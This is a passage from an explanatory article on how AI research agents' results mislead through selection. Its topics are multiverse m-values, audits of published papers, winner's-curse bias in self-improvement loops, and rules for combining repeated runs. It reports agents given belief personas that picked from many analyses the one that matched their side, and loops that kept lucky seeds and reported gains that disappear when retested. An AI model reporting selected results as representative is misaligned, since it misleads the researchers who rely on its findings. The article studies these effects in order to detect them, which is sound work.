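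Most of the reported analyses passed review. Codex, a different AI system, found no error serious enough to make the analysis untrustworthy in 137 of the 160, or 86%. Three human reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics or related fields also judged each of 40 analyses without knowing that agents had produced them, and a majority passed 31, or 78%. The human reviewers often disagreed, so their verdicts are an imprecise measure of quality. But Codex's pass rates were similar for both sides of each question, which suggests that the opposing conclusions didn't come from worse work on one side. The reviewers saw a summary of the final analysis but not the 99 alternatives, so they couldn't have detected the selection.

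The personas probably had more influence than a passing mention of a belief would. Miao and colleagues told their agents to recall their perspective before every round and required them to vary their analyses widely. Alizadeh and colleagues described the researcher's belief without requiring such a search, and found no clear change in verdicts. Neutral reruns of one agent should therefore differ less than Miao and colleagues' agents did. The gap was close to zero in the first round, so limiting how long an agent may search should also reduce it.

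### The m-value

One way to expose selection is to run the alternative analyses too. A multiverse analysis, which Sara Steegen and colleagues introduced in 2016, runs every defensible combination of choices. Seven choices with three options each give 2,187 analyses. A specification curve, from Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, sorts all the estimates from lowest to highest and shows the choices behind each one. Both methods used to take a lot of work, but Jessica (2026) points out in *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* that a user can now ask Claude Code to replicate a paper's analysis and add whatever variations they want.

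Miao and colleagues used their agents' logs to draw such a curve for the immigration question. They added 20 agents with a neutral persona, which brought the total to about 6,000 models, and 4,392 of these passed review. The median estimate was close to zero, and 71% of estimates were negative. The choice of immigration measure mattered most. Models that used the number of immigrants living in a country mostly gave negative estimates, while those that used the number arriving tended to give positive ones. Agents with the pro-immigration persona chose the number arriving more often.

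The m-value measures how unusual a reported result is among all these alternatives. Let *t*₀ be the reported result and *T* the result of a defensible analysis drawn at random from the analysis space, applied to the same data. Then

*m* = 2 × min{ Pr(*T* ≤ *t*₀), Pr(*T* ≥ *t*₀) }.

The m-value is the share of analyses with results at least as extreme as the reported one in the same direction, doubled to allow for equally extreme results in the other direction. It compares the reported result with those from other analyses of the same data, whereas a p-value is about repeating the same analysis on new data.

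Nobody can list every defensible analysis, so Miao and colleagues estimate the m-value with a method they call Agentic Bootstrap:

1. A language model writes personas for the question, some with opposing beliefs and one with none.
2. Several agents work independently with each persona and log every model they fit, including those they don't report.
3. Reviewing agents repair what they can in each logged analysis and discard those with serious errors.
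4. The results that remain form the reference distribution.
5. The researcher counts how many are at least as extreme as the reported result on the same side, divides by the total, and doubles the answer.

Suppose a paper reports that nappers' blood pressure is 6 points lower, and agents produce 200 defensible analyses of the same survey. If five of them find that it is at least 6 points lower, the m-value is 2 × 5/200, or 0.05. If the analyses were independent, the standard error of this estimate would be about 0.02. But an agent bases each analysis on its earlier ones, so 200 analyses from two runs would be much less informative than one from each of 200 runs. Miao and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole runs when they calculate the uncertainty.

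If every researcher picked a defensible analysis at random and reported the result, 5% of them would still get an m-value of 0.05 or lower, so a single low m-value doesn't prove selection. An excess of low values across many reports is more informative. Miao and colleagues calculated m-values for 897 analyses by the 42 human teams, and 13.5% were below 0.05. Among statistically significant results, the share was 40% for the human teams and 16.7% for the agents. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting.

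### When the unusual analysis is right

The human results could also look extreme because the agents tried too narrow a range of analyses. About a fifth of the human analyses used types of model that no agent had tried. Similarly, the agents in the stock-market study all fitted straight-line trends. A team that used a method the agents neglect could get a low m-value without having selected its analysis for the result.

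More generally, an m-value depends on how often the agents make each choice. Suppose 180 of the 200 analyses of naps include people who take blood-pressure medication, 20 leave them out, and all five of the extreme results come from those 20. If the agents had split evenly between the two options, 100 analyses would have left these people out, and we would expect 25 of them to give extreme results. The m-value would then be 2 × 25/200, or 0.25 instead of 0.05, even though the data and the published result were the same.

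Miao and colleagues tested this partly by building a second reference distribution with Codex. The two distributions ranked the human results very similarly and agreed 93% of the time on whether a value was below 0.05. But both systems received the same seven categories of choice to vary, so they could share the same gaps. The reference distribution also includes models that agents found while searching for support for their personas. This widens the distribution, so a result from a similar search may look more ordinary than it should.

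Balaji and colleagues designed *ForkSCOPE* to find choices that a prepared list omits. They report that about a third of the 1,120 items that Bertran and colleagues recovered from their agents' analyses didn't fit the fixed list of categories, and that at least one decision outside the list changed a conclusion. In *ForkSCOPE*, a language model reads each run's code and report, extracts every decision, and links it to the lines that carry it out. The system then groups decisions that answer the same question, and a person settles the doubtful cases. The system also marks decisions that appear in the code but not in the written report.

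A more basic problem is that the right analysis may be rare, even in a complete list. Suppose some people nap because heart disease makes them tired, and the disease also affects their blood pressure. If only one run in 50 adjusts for the disease, its estimate may be far from the others and have a very low m-value. A reader who used the m-value to choose between analyses would reject the best one.

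A finding with a high m-value can also be false. If the 2,000 adults are an unlucky sample, every defensible analysis could show the same false effect, and the reported result would look typical. The m-value is therefore useful for deciding which findings to examine more closely, but it isn't evidence for or against a finding.

### Listing the choices first

Gao and Xiao propose a different method in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, in which agents judge each choice on its merits before anyone has seen what result it gives. One agent reads a published paper, its data and its code, and lists the choices the researchers could have made. A second agent grades each option as valid, questionable or invalid, and decides which test of significance is appropriate. A third agent then writes a program that runs a grid of the remaining options, and a fourth checks the program. The checks found five serious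 errors across ten papers, and the agents fixed or rebutted each one in writing before they reported any results.

This method gives an analysis no extra weight when many agents choose it, and a common mistake can't outweigh a rare correct analysis if the second agent recognises the mistake. Its main measure is the survival rate, the share of valid analyses in which the effect is in the published direction and significant at the 5% level.

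Gao and Xiao applied it to ten papers from a leading management journal, running 1,755 analyses in total. They reproduced the main estimate of every paper from the original data. They don't name the papers because they want to assess the method, not individual researchers. The table lists separate results for the two papers that each made two claims.

| Paper | Analyses | Published direction | Survival rate | A choice that mattered |
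|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 216 | 100% | 30% | Which variables to adjust for |
| B | 243 | 72% | 9% | How to calculate standard errors |
| C | 176 | 95% | 3% | How to calculate standard errors |
| D, first claim | 96 | 99% | 78% | Whom to include |
| D, second claim | 96 | 40% | 7% | Whom to include |
| E | 108 | 22% | 0% | Which comparison group to use |
| F, main claim | 96 | 100% | 67% | How to express the treatment |
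| F, second claim | 74 | 68% | 20% | How to express the treatment |
| G | 110 | 95% | 17% | How to clean the data |
| H | 180 | 77% | 0% | Which significance test to use |
| I | 168 | 64% | 10% | Whether to adjust for earlier trends |
| J | 192 | 93% | 47% | Whether an effect appears too early |

The direction of an effect was usually more robust than its statistical significance. In Paper C, whole areas received the treatment together, but the published analysis calculated standard errors as if smaller units had received it separately. This made the data seem to contain more independent information than they did. Correcting the error raised the p-value of the paper's own analysis from below 0.001 to 0.150. The median estimate was slightly larger than the published one, so the effect may well be real, but the evidence for it is much weaker than Paper C reported.

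Paper E shows how a once-common analysis can mislead. It studied a treatment that reached different groups at different times, and it compared newly treated groups partly with groups already treated. If the earlier groups are still changing because of the treatment, the comparison is distorted. Without such comparisons, 78% of the estimates had the opposite sign to the published one, though only one of those was significant. Econometricians did not widely explain this problem until around 2021. An m-value based on the analyses that were usual before then would probably have favoured the published result and made the corrected one look extreme.

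The audit could also strengthen the evidence for a paper's finding. All 216 analyses of Paper A found an effect in the same direction as the published one. When Gao and Xiao replaced the date of the policy change with each of 172 false dates, few of the false dates gave such consistently positive results. But Paper A had adjusted for variables that the policy might have affected, and without those adjustments the effect was about half as large.

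A survival rate isn't the probability that a finding is true. A real effect can fail to reach significance in low-powered analyses, and an analysis can be significant for the wrong reason. In Paper J, 91 of the 192 analyses supported the published claim, but 90 of those also found an effect before the treatment. Gao and Xiao didn't draw the ten papers as a single random sample, so the average survival rate doesn't describe the journal or research in general.

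Five of the ten papers contained an explicit assurance of robustness that their own data didn't support. In one, the researchers stated that a different way of calculating standard errors made no difference, but every main result lost its statistical significance under that method. Many of the choices that most affected the results received little or no discussion. These checks cost between $28 and $96 per paper, so readers no longer have to rely on the alternatives that the original researchers chose to report. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, ran automated reproduction and sensitivity checks on the data and code of 4,452 economics articles and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices.

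Even when the choices are judged in advance, the judges may disagree. When Gao and Xiao repeated their audit with a model from another company, it reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. On three others, the two models chose different significance tests. No analysis of Paper H survived the first model's test, while 38% survived the second's. On Paper I, the second model omitted the adjustment for earlier trends, and 46% of analyses survived instead of 10%. In every case that Gao and Xiao observed, overlooking a choice made the published finding look more robust, so they recommend that researchers combine the lists of several models.

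## Does the best result of many runs hold up when it is repeated?

Selection can also exaggerate real findings. This matters most for agents that try to improve something, such as a program or a trained model. They usually make a change, score the new version, keep it if it beats the old one, and repeat. The final score is the best of dozens or even thousands, and a second test of the same version often gives a lower one.

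### Why the best score is usually too high

Suppose an agent tries to improve a model that predicts blood pressure from people's habits. It makes ten changes that have no real effect, and chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of about one point. On average, the best of the ten will appear about 1.5 points better than the original. If the researcher tests that version again, the expected improvement is zero. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder has often overestimated the prize's value the most.

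More attempts make the problem worse, but slowly.

| Useless changes tried | Average apparent gain of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |

Usually some changes do help. If the true effects of the changes have a standard deviation of *s* and the noise has one of *e*, the real share of the best version's lead over the average version is

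*s*² / (*s*² + *e*²).

If true quality across runs and measurement error each have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs can be expected to score 2.2 points above the average, and 1.1 of those points reflect a real difference in quality. The agent is still right to pick the top scorer, but the researcher should expect half of its lead to disappear in a new test.

A loop can also make a program worse while its measured scores rise. A change that lowers the true score by one point, again with one point of noise, will beat the original in 16% of tests. In those tests it will look about half a point better on average, so an agent that keeps the change will record a gain even though the true score fell.

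### When a new seed looks like an improvement

Machine-learning researchers had this problem long before they had agents. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (2018), Henderson and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times with identical settings and different random seeds. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the averages differed so much that a reader could have mistaken them for results from two different algorithms. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier and colleagues, 2021) found that the choice of data for training and testing often caused more variation than a model's random starting point.

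The size of this noise is hard to guess. Thomas (2026) had tried several ways to improve a small language model, with gains of 0.3% to 2%. *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i* describes training seven more models to see whether chance could explain those gains. The random starting weights mattered quite a lot, while other randomness during training had little effect.

An agent that keeps whatever scores best will eventually keep a lucky seed. This happened in autoresearch, a project that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. According to Fortune (2026), the agent can change only one file, has one measurable score to improve, and gets a fixed time for each experiment. Each experiment trains a small language model for five minutes, and a lower score means the model is better at predicting text it has not trained on.

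Karpathy published a chart of the improvements the agent had kept. In a Hacker News discussion that simonpure started, a commenter pointed out that the last improvement was "random seed 42 -> 137". In a later session, seed 137 didn't help, and neither did a change to the start of training that had seemed useful before. Karpathy commented that such results are fragile.

The model trained with the new seed predicted the test text slightly better, so someone who wanted only that model could keep it. But the result doesn't help anyone train another model.

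Lucky seeds can't explain the project's overall progress, however. *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained* (anwarshamim01) reports that 126 experiments lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697, an improvement of 0.0282. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) estimates that changing the seed on the same task moves the score by about 0.0007. With that much noise, the best of 126 useless changes would appear to improve the score by only about 0.0018. The project's changes also worked on a larger model, where they helped cut the time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

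In *GitSwarm* (2026), a system of 20 agents lowered the score much further, from 0.9927 to 0.9052, with 1,465 successful evaluations in 24 hours of computing. Seed noise is far too small to explain that drop, but some of it may still be luck. The agents scored every version on the same text, so some of their changes may suit that text in particular, and new seeds wouldn't reveal this. *GitSwarm* acknowledges that its best score, from a longer run, was not measured on separate held-out data.

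Small gains late in a search deserve the most suspicion. *Rehearse* (2026) examined the logs of another optimisation system and found that 70% of changes improved the score in the first two rounds, but only 43% did from the sixth round onwards. Among the successful changes, the average gain fell from 3.6% to 0.3%. If the noise stays the same while the gains shrink, a growing share of the changes the agent keeps will have scored better only by luck.

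In an experiment by the research company Prolific, nearly all of the results may have been due to luck. An agent ran 45 experiments to train a model that predicts which of two answers people prefer. Only one scored above the 50% expected from guessing, at 50.8%. When the agent tried to reproduce that result, it scored 45.4%. It then made further changes to the version that had scored 50.8%. Each change scored slightly better than the one before, but none did better than guessing.

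Small margins can also decide competitions. Agents at the AI company Prime Intellect made about 10,000 runs to reduce the number of steps needed to train a language model, and the record fell by 2%, from 2,990 steps to 2,930. In *the era of (auto) research*, a talk on a similar experiment, Bakouch (2026) explained that a record has to pass a statistical test so that an agent can't win by choosing a favorable random seed.

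### How far off a loop's own score can be

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested this by having small Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions for three tasks: sorting questions by type, sorting bank customers' queries, and solving school maths problems. In each round, the model was given some of its failures and wrote four new versions of its instructions. The loop adopted the best version if it beat the current one on a small set of test questions, which stayed the same in every round. Hu and Tang then scored the result on 600 questions that the loop had never used.

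The loops' final scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 test questions, depending on the task and model, and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. Luck affects the score more when the test set is small, since one lucky answer out of 16 adds about six points. For a model that gets half its answers right, the standard deviation of the score is 12.5 points with 16 questions and about three with 256.

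To predict how much a loop will overstate a gain, Hu and Tang split the measured gain of each new version into three parts:

measured gain = true gain + shared error + own error.

The shared error arises because the loop compares all four versions with the same current instructions on the same questions. If the current instructions happened to do badly on those questions, all four versions look good. On fresh questions this error averages zero, but the loop still picks the version with the luckiest error of its own. The expected overstatement is then

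(1 − *h*) × *σ* × *c*,

where *σ* = √(*s*² + *e*²) measures how much the versions' scores differ, *h* = *s*²/*σ*² is the real share of those differences, and *c* is the apparent gain from the table of useless changes, about 1.03 for four versions. Suppose the true effects vary by two points and each version's own error by six. Then *σ* is 6.3 and *h* is 0.1, so the loop will overstate the best version's gain by 0.9 × 6.3 × 1.03, or about 5.9 points.

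For changes that loops adopted in the first round, the model worked well on average but was off by several points on individual tasks. Once adjusted for the fact that a loop adopts only versions that score higher, it predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points with 16 questions and 3.8 with 64. The actual figures were 9.1 and 3.2. The model no longer applies in later rounds, because the loop has already used the questions to choose its current instructions.

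Most proposals did harm. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of new versions were real improvements, depending on the task and model. Hu and Tang tried three stricter rules for accepting a new version with 16 questions, but none beat keeping the top scorer over whole runs. A rule that weighed each gain against results from a pilot study ended 2.1 points lower on average. Choosing a version on half the questions and confirming it on the other half ended 1.6 points lower. Both differences could be due to chance.

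The third rule, a conventional significance test, clearly did worse on sorting questions, losing 7.4 points for the smaller model and 12.3 for the larger one. With so few questions, a new version can hardly ever pass the test. To reach the 5% level, it must correctly answer at least five questions that the old version got wrong and miss none that the old version got right, which is a gain of at least 31 points on a 16-question test.

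Hu and Tang suggest another reason why strict rules didn't help. Once a loop adopts a version with a lucky score, later versions have to beat that score on the same questions, so the simple rule may already be stricter than it looks. They call this lock-in, but their experiments don't separate it from other explanations.

Using 256 questions instead of 16 raised the real gains on sorting questions, from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smaller model. It made no clear difference on maths problems, where no version of the loop gained much. More test questions made the reported score more accurate in general, but improved the final instructions only on some tasks.

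Hu and Tang also found the bias with a newer Qwen model that began with competent instructions, and with GEPA, a widely used tool that improves instructions automatically. The table shows their results with 16 test questions.

| System | Task | Gain on the 16 questions | Gain on 600 unused questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer Qwen model | Sorting questions | 12.5 points | −2.2 points |
| Newer Qwen model | Bank queries | 14.1 | 0.0 |
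| GEPA | Sorting questions | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| GEPA | Bank queries | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GEPA | Maths problems | 6.2 | −0.9 |

GEPA's published gains were measured on separate test sets, so the table doesn't cast doubt on them. The table does show what users would believe if they relied on the score the tool displays. Testing the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the bias on average, though a single estimate was still off by about six points.

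### Gains in a model that never changed

An average score can hide which problems a model has learned to solve, so researchers sometimes count them individually. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Gains* that luck distorts these counts too. They gave the same tests to a language model that trains on its own answers and to an untrained copy.

The copy attempted each of 60 competition maths problems 128 times and never solved 25 of them. In a second round of 128 attempts at each problem, it solved seven of those 25 at least once. A common measure of new abilities would count those seven problems, 28% of the 25, as gains, even though the copy had learned nothing.

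This is the winner's curse in reverse. Picking the problems the model never solved also picks some that it failed only through bad luck. If the model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it will fail all 128 attempts 28% of the time. In the next 128, it will succeed at least once 72% of the time, and the researcher will record a new ability even though the model's chance of success has not changed.

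Xu and colleagues first considered requiring two successes instead of one. That removed every false gain in this single comparison, because the copy had solved each of the seven problems exactly once. But when they compared their 11 evaluations of the untrained model with one another, in 110 ordered comparisons, the stricter rule still produced false gains on 5.8% of the problems. They replaced it with a significance test that compares each problem's post-training results against all 1,408 attempts by the untrained model. This test found no false gains when they held out each untrained evaluation in turn.

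When the training was repeated with different seeds, a method that trained the model on its most common answers changed its accuracy by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points. Someone who ran it once could have reported a success or a failure. Another method, which trained the model only on answers known to be correct, raised accuracy by 5.6 to 6.9 points with every seed.

### Does the program work, or the idea?

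A gain that holds up with new seeds and new data may still be specific to one program. An agent might report that grouping naps by length improves the blood-pressure model, when the improvement depends on how its code formed the groups. Another agent with the same idea would write different code and might find no improvement.

In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens. They wrote short descriptions of ideas for improving a standard prediction model, such as removing uninformative variables or stopping training early. Agents then turned each description into code many times, working independently each time. The study covers 3,048 attempts on 31 prediction tasks.

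Attempts at the same idea often gave similar results. For one typical idea, 12 programs that followed the description scored between 86.25% and 87.5% on the same 160 test cases, a difference of two cases. Across ideas, the standard deviation between programs was about one percentage point, which is small but larger than many of the gains the agents were looking for.

The main comparison used 18 tasks with four ideas each. Ning and colleagues picked the idea whose five programs had the best average score, then tested the best of those five programs on new data alongside 12 fresh programs written from the same description. Agents worked either with a few limited calls to a language model or in an open coding session. The table shows the average gain over the original model, in percentage points of accuracy.

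| | Limited calls | Coding session |
|---|---|---|
| Selected program, on the data used to select it | about 0.7 | about 1.5 |
| Selected program, on new data | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Fresh programs for the same idea, on new data | 0.10 | 0.35 |

The fall from the first row to the second is partly the winner's curse, though the programs also had more training data in the final test. The fall from the second row to the third occurs because some programs were better versions of the idea than others. Differences between programs partly carried over from one set of data to the other, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.68. The selected program kept an advantage of 0.38 points with limited calls and 0.45 in coding sessions, which a new implementation would, on average, lose.

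The evidence for this advantage is fairly weak. It comes from a secondary comparison, though Ning and colleagues planned it before seeing the final results. In their four main tests, they examined whether judging each idea by more programs, or by its best program instead of its average, helps pick a better idea. None of these tests showed a clear difference.

A few tasks also account for most of the advantage, which was 0.02 to 0.03 points on the median task. Part of the average advantage comes from fresh programs that crashed or strayed from the description, which Ning and colleagues counted as losses. When they kept only programs that an AI reviewer judged faithful, the advantage in coding sessions was 0.33 points, and removing a single task reduced it to 0.01. The tasks were small and the ideas simple, so the result could be quite different for a new way to train a large language model.

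Even so, it is useful to distinguish a program from its idea because the two need different tests. A clinic that wants to use the agent's blood-pressure model can test that exact program on new patients, and it doesn't matter whether anyone could write another one as good. A researcher who wants to recommend grouping naps by length needs to know how well the idea works in other people's code. To test that, someone has to implement the idea again from its description, without seeing the successful program. Karpathy's seed 137 is an extreme case because the program scored better with no idea behind it.

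### New implementations or new seeds

Someone who tests an idea has to divide a budget between writing new programs and running each one with more seeds. Ning and colleagues apply a standard formula from survey sampling. If there are *J* programs with *K* seeds each, the variance of the idea's average score is

*σ*_M² / *J* + *σ*_R² / (*JK*),

where *σ*_M is the standard deviation between programs and *σ*_R the standard deviation between seeds. More seeds reduce only the second term, while more programs reduce both. But programs also cost more. If a new program costs *c*_M to write and each seed costs *c*_R to run, the total cost is *J*(*c*_M + *Kc*_R). For a fixed budget, the variance is smallest when

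*K* = (*σ*_R / *σ*_M) × √(*c*_M / *c*_R).

For example, suppose scores vary by one point both between programs and between seeds. Writing a program with the agent costs $4, and running it with one seed costs $1. The formula gives *K* = 1 × √4 = 2, so a researcher with $60 should pay for ten programs and run each with two seeds.

| Programs | Seeds for each | Cost | Standard error of the average |
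|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | $60 | 0.41 points |
| 10 | 2 | $60 | 0.39 |
| 6 | 6 | $60 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 56 | $60 | 1.01 |

The first three rows are nearly the same, so the exact split matters little as long as there are several programs. The last row is much worse because, after 56 seeds, the researcher knows one program's average very precisely but still can't tell whether that program is typical of the idea.

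In Ning and colleagues' experiments, it was best to run each program with only one seed. Seeds mattered little, since 69% to 83% of the programs scored exactly the same with all three seeds. When the agent had limited calls, writing and checking a program took 2.6 times as long as running it with one seed, and a second seed would have been worthwhile only if it had taken about 13 times as long. In a coding session, it took 3.7 times as long, and the threshold was 9.5. The best number of seeds can differ between ideas. For early stopping, for instance, seeds caused more of the variation than programs did.

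When training takes days and an agent can write the code in minutes, the formula again favours one seed per program, because running an extra seed takes nearly as long as writing and training a new implementation. But the formula applies only to testing an idea. A researcher who plans to reuse one program should test that program on new seeds and new data.

### Repeating the whole search

A researcher can also restart the agent from the beginning to test whether it reliably finds improvements. The results can vary far more than those of retraining one finished program. *Rehearse* ran five searches with an ordinary autoresearch loop to improve a time-series forecasting model. The searches reduced the model's error by 31%, 60%, 31%, 33% and 45%. Someone who saw only the 60% result would expect much more from the loop than it usually achieves.

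*AutoScientists* describes a team of agents that performed more consistently. The agents propose experiments, criticise one another's proposals and build on a shared best program. In one task, they improved an existing model that predicts how mutations in a coronavirus protein affect its binding to human cells. Three independent searches raised the correlation between predicted and measured binding from 0.747 to 0.838 ± 0.004, compared with 0.809 ± 0.006 for three searches by a single autoresearch agent with the same number of experiments.

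The best of the team's three searches reached 0.840, barely above the average, so picking the best one added little luck to the result. But each search had also selected its final program by its score on this one dataset, so all three scores could be too high by a similar amount. Similar scores don't show that the searches found the same method, since different changes can produce the same gain.

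The results also depend on the starting point. When the agents had to build a model for the protein from scratch, three searches averaged only 0.663 ± 0.025, with a much wider spread.

The evidence for the team is weaker on Karpathy's language-model task. After 50 experiments, the team had reached 0.9777 and the single agent 0.9790. Gao and colleagues treat differences below about 0.0015 as possible seed noise, and this difference is 0.0013. They also ran each version of their system only once on this task. They estimated the noise by retraining finished programs, so their estimate doesn't include the variation between whole searches, which may be larger.

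They do guard against lucky scores within a search. If the shared best program ranks first by luck, every later comparison uses a false baseline, which they call "champion pollution". The system therefore retests small gains with a second seed. In a further 93 experiments, the team accepted seven improvements, while the single agent found none in 100. One of the seven, however, was only a new estimate of the noise in the starting program's score.

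The strongest evidence for the protein model came from other data. Gao and colleagues took the program from the best search and applied its method unchanged to a standard collection of 217 protein datasets, where it raised the average correlation from 0.657 to 0.700. The improvement therefore extends beyond the dataset the agents had worked on. Testing whether another programmer could get the same gain from a description of the method would require new implementations.

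## How many runs are needed, and how many must agree?

A researcher may rerun an agent to see a rare finding at least once, to estimate how often the agent reports it, or to decide whether it is true. The researcher can calculate how many runs the first two aims need. For the third, statistical rules can limit false findings no matter how strongly the runs depend on one another.

### Seeing a rare finding once

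The formula for pass@*k*, the chance of at least one success, also gives the number of runs that a rare finding needs. If the finding appears on a share *p* of runs, a 95% chance of seeing it takes *n* runs, where

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

At a recurrence rate of 10%, that is 29 runs.

| Recurrence rate | Runs for an 80% chance | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 30% | 5 | 9 | 13 |
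| 10% | 16 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 32 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 161 | 299 | 459 |

For rare findings, the 95% column is roughly three divided by the recurrence rate. Correlation between runs doesn't change these numbers, because the rate is for one agent on one dataset and already includes any error that the data cause in every run. But the numbers hold only if the runs are isolated from one another and the agent stays the same. If the provider updates the model halfway through, the researcher is mixing two rates.

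A researcher can't know a finding's recurrence rate in advance, but can choose the lowest rate worth paying to detect. At the $1.68 a run that Miao and colleagues paid, a 95% chance of seeing a finding that appears in one of every 100 runs costs about $500. Conversely, if a finding appears in none of 29 runs, the researcher can be 95% confident that its recurrence rate is below 10%.

### Estimating the recurrence rate

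Three reports in ten runs are a very imprecise estimate. A common 95% interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson proposed in 1927, is

(*x* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*x*(1 − *x*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *x* is the observed share, *n* the number of runs and *z* = 1.96. For three in ten, it runs from about 11% to 60%.

| Reports | Runs | 95% interval for the recurrence rate |
|---|---|---|
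| 3 | 10 | 11% to 60% |
| 12 | 40 | 18% to 45% |
| 30 | 100 | 22% to 40% |
| 300 | 1,000 | 27% to 33% |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many runs. If none of ten runs reports the finding, the agent's true rate of reporting it could still be as high as 26%, because an agent with that rate would miss it in all ten runs 5% of the time.

Comparing two rates takes even more runs. Suppose the researcher rewords the instructions and the finding appears in six of ten runs instead of three. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.37, so the new wording may have had no effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 30% to 60%, the researcher would need about 42 runs with each wording.

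The researcher should also choose the number of runs beforehand. Running the agent until it reports the finding a third time, then dividing three by the number of runs, overstates the rate on average. If the third report comes on the tenth run, this gives 30%, while the unbiased estimate is (3 − 1)/(10 − 1), or about 22%.

Even 1,000 runs would show only how often this agent reports an effect in this survey, not whether there is one.

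### How many must agree

To use agreement as a test, the researcher needs to know how often several runs would be wrong together. Suppose each run has a false-positive rate *f*. If naps do nothing, *K* runs will produce *Kf* false reports on average, whether or not the runs are independent. If *k* or more false reports occur with probability *q*, they contribute at least *kq* to that average. Therefore

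*q* ≤ *Kf* / *k*.

With ten runs and a false-positive rate of 5% per run, the chance of three or more false reports is 1.2% if the runs are independent. If their errors are correlated, the chance can be as high as 10 × 0.05/3, or 17%. This happens if one dataset in six produces false reports in exactly three runs, picked at random, and the other datasets produce none, so each run is still wrong 5% of the time.

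The table shows how many of ten runs must report an effect to keep the overall false-positive rate at 5% or below.

| False-positive rate of one run | If runs are independent | However dependent they are |
|---|---|---|
| 34% | 7 | No number is enough |
| 5% | 3 | 10 |
| 3% | 2 | 6 |
| 1% | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5% | 1 | 1 |

Claude Opus 5.5 had a false-positive rate of 34% in Liu's simulated stock data, so even ten matching reports can't guarantee a rate below 34%. After Liu added the sentence asking for a 5% significance level, the rate fell to 3%, and six matching reports out of ten would be enough to guarantee a rate of at most 5%. But the 3% comes from only a few errors in 110 datasets, so a careful researcher would ask for more than six.

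The last column describes the worst case, and real agents will usually do better. But a researcher who uses that column's values doesn't have to estimate the run correlation, which requires many datasets with known answers.

### Combining p-values

A verdict of yes or no discards information, since a p-value of 0.001 and one of 0.049 both count as a yes. If each run reports a p-value for the same hypothesis, the researcher can combine them with a rule that Bernhard Rüger published in 1978. Vovk, Wang and Wang (2020), in *Admissible ways of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence*, state it as follows. Sort the *K* p-values and let *p*₍*k*₎ be the *k*-th smallest. Then

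(*K*/*k*) × *p*₍*k*₎

is itself a valid p-value, however dependent the runs are, provided that the researcher chose *k* before seeing the results.

The proof repeats the argument about false reports. The combined p-value is at most *α* when at least *k* of the runs have p-values of at most *kα*/*K*. If there is no effect, each run has a p-value that small with probability at most *kα*/*K*, so on average at most *kα* runs do. By Markov's inequality, the probability that *k* or more do is at most *kα*/*k* = *α*. Ramdas and Wang (2024) derive this and many other rules from the same inequality in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*.

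Setting *k* to 1 gives the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smallest of ten p-values by ten. Setting *k* to half of *K* gives twice the median. No factor smaller than two works in general. Suppose that on one in ten datasets with no effect, a random half of the runs get p-values below 0.05, and on the other datasets none do. Each run gives a false positive on 5% of these datasets, but the median (the fifth smallest of ten) falls below 0.05 on 10% of them.

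Now suppose ten runs on the nap survey report p-values of 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. A researcher who had fixed *k* = 3 gets 10/3 × 0.01, or 0.033. One who picks *k* = 3 because three values turned out small has chosen the test after seeing the data. Gerhard Hommel's correction of 1983 allows for that choice. It takes the smallest result over all values of *k* and multiplies it by

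1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*K*,

which is 2.93 for ten runs. The combined p-value is then about 0.098, and the finding is no longer significant at the 5% level. Vovk and colleagues developed a more powerful version of Hommel's rule, but it gives the same answer for these ten values.

Other valid rules use averages of the p-values, and the choice of rule makes a large difference.

| Rule, chosen in advance | Combined p-value |
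|---|---|
| 10 × the smallest (Bonferroni) | 0.10 |
| 10/3 × the third smallest | 0.033 |
| 2 × the median | 0.60 |
| Hommel's correction | 0.098 |
| 2 × the average | 0.71 |
| 2.72 × the geometric mean | 0.39 |
| 5.14 × the harmonic mean | 0.16 |

A researcher who tries all seven rules and reports the lowest p-value reintroduces the forking-paths problem. The best rule to choose beforehand depends on what the evidence is likely to look like. The Bonferroni correction needs only one very small p-value, while the median and the average work better when runs broadly agree. In simulations in Gasparin's thesis *Combining evidence under dependence* (2025), the Bonferroni correction detected more effects when p-values were nearly independent and fewer when they were strongly dependent. Runs on one dataset are often strongly dependent, which favours the median or the average.

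But that doesn't always hold. *MATCH* (2026), which tests hypotheses about unusual kinds of data such as shapes, compared rules for combining the p-values from 20 repeats of a randomised test. The Cauchy combination, whose error guarantee is only approximate when the p-values are dependent, detected the most effects, followed by the smallest p-value and then the harmonic mean.

### Using the order of the runs

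Statisticians developed many of these rules for statistical methods whose results vary from run to run. In sample splitting, for example, a researcher divides the data at random, uses one part to choose a model and tests it on the other. A different split can give a very different p-value, a problem Nicolai Meinshausen and colleagues called a "p-value lottery" in 2009. The usual remedy is to repeat the split and combine the results.

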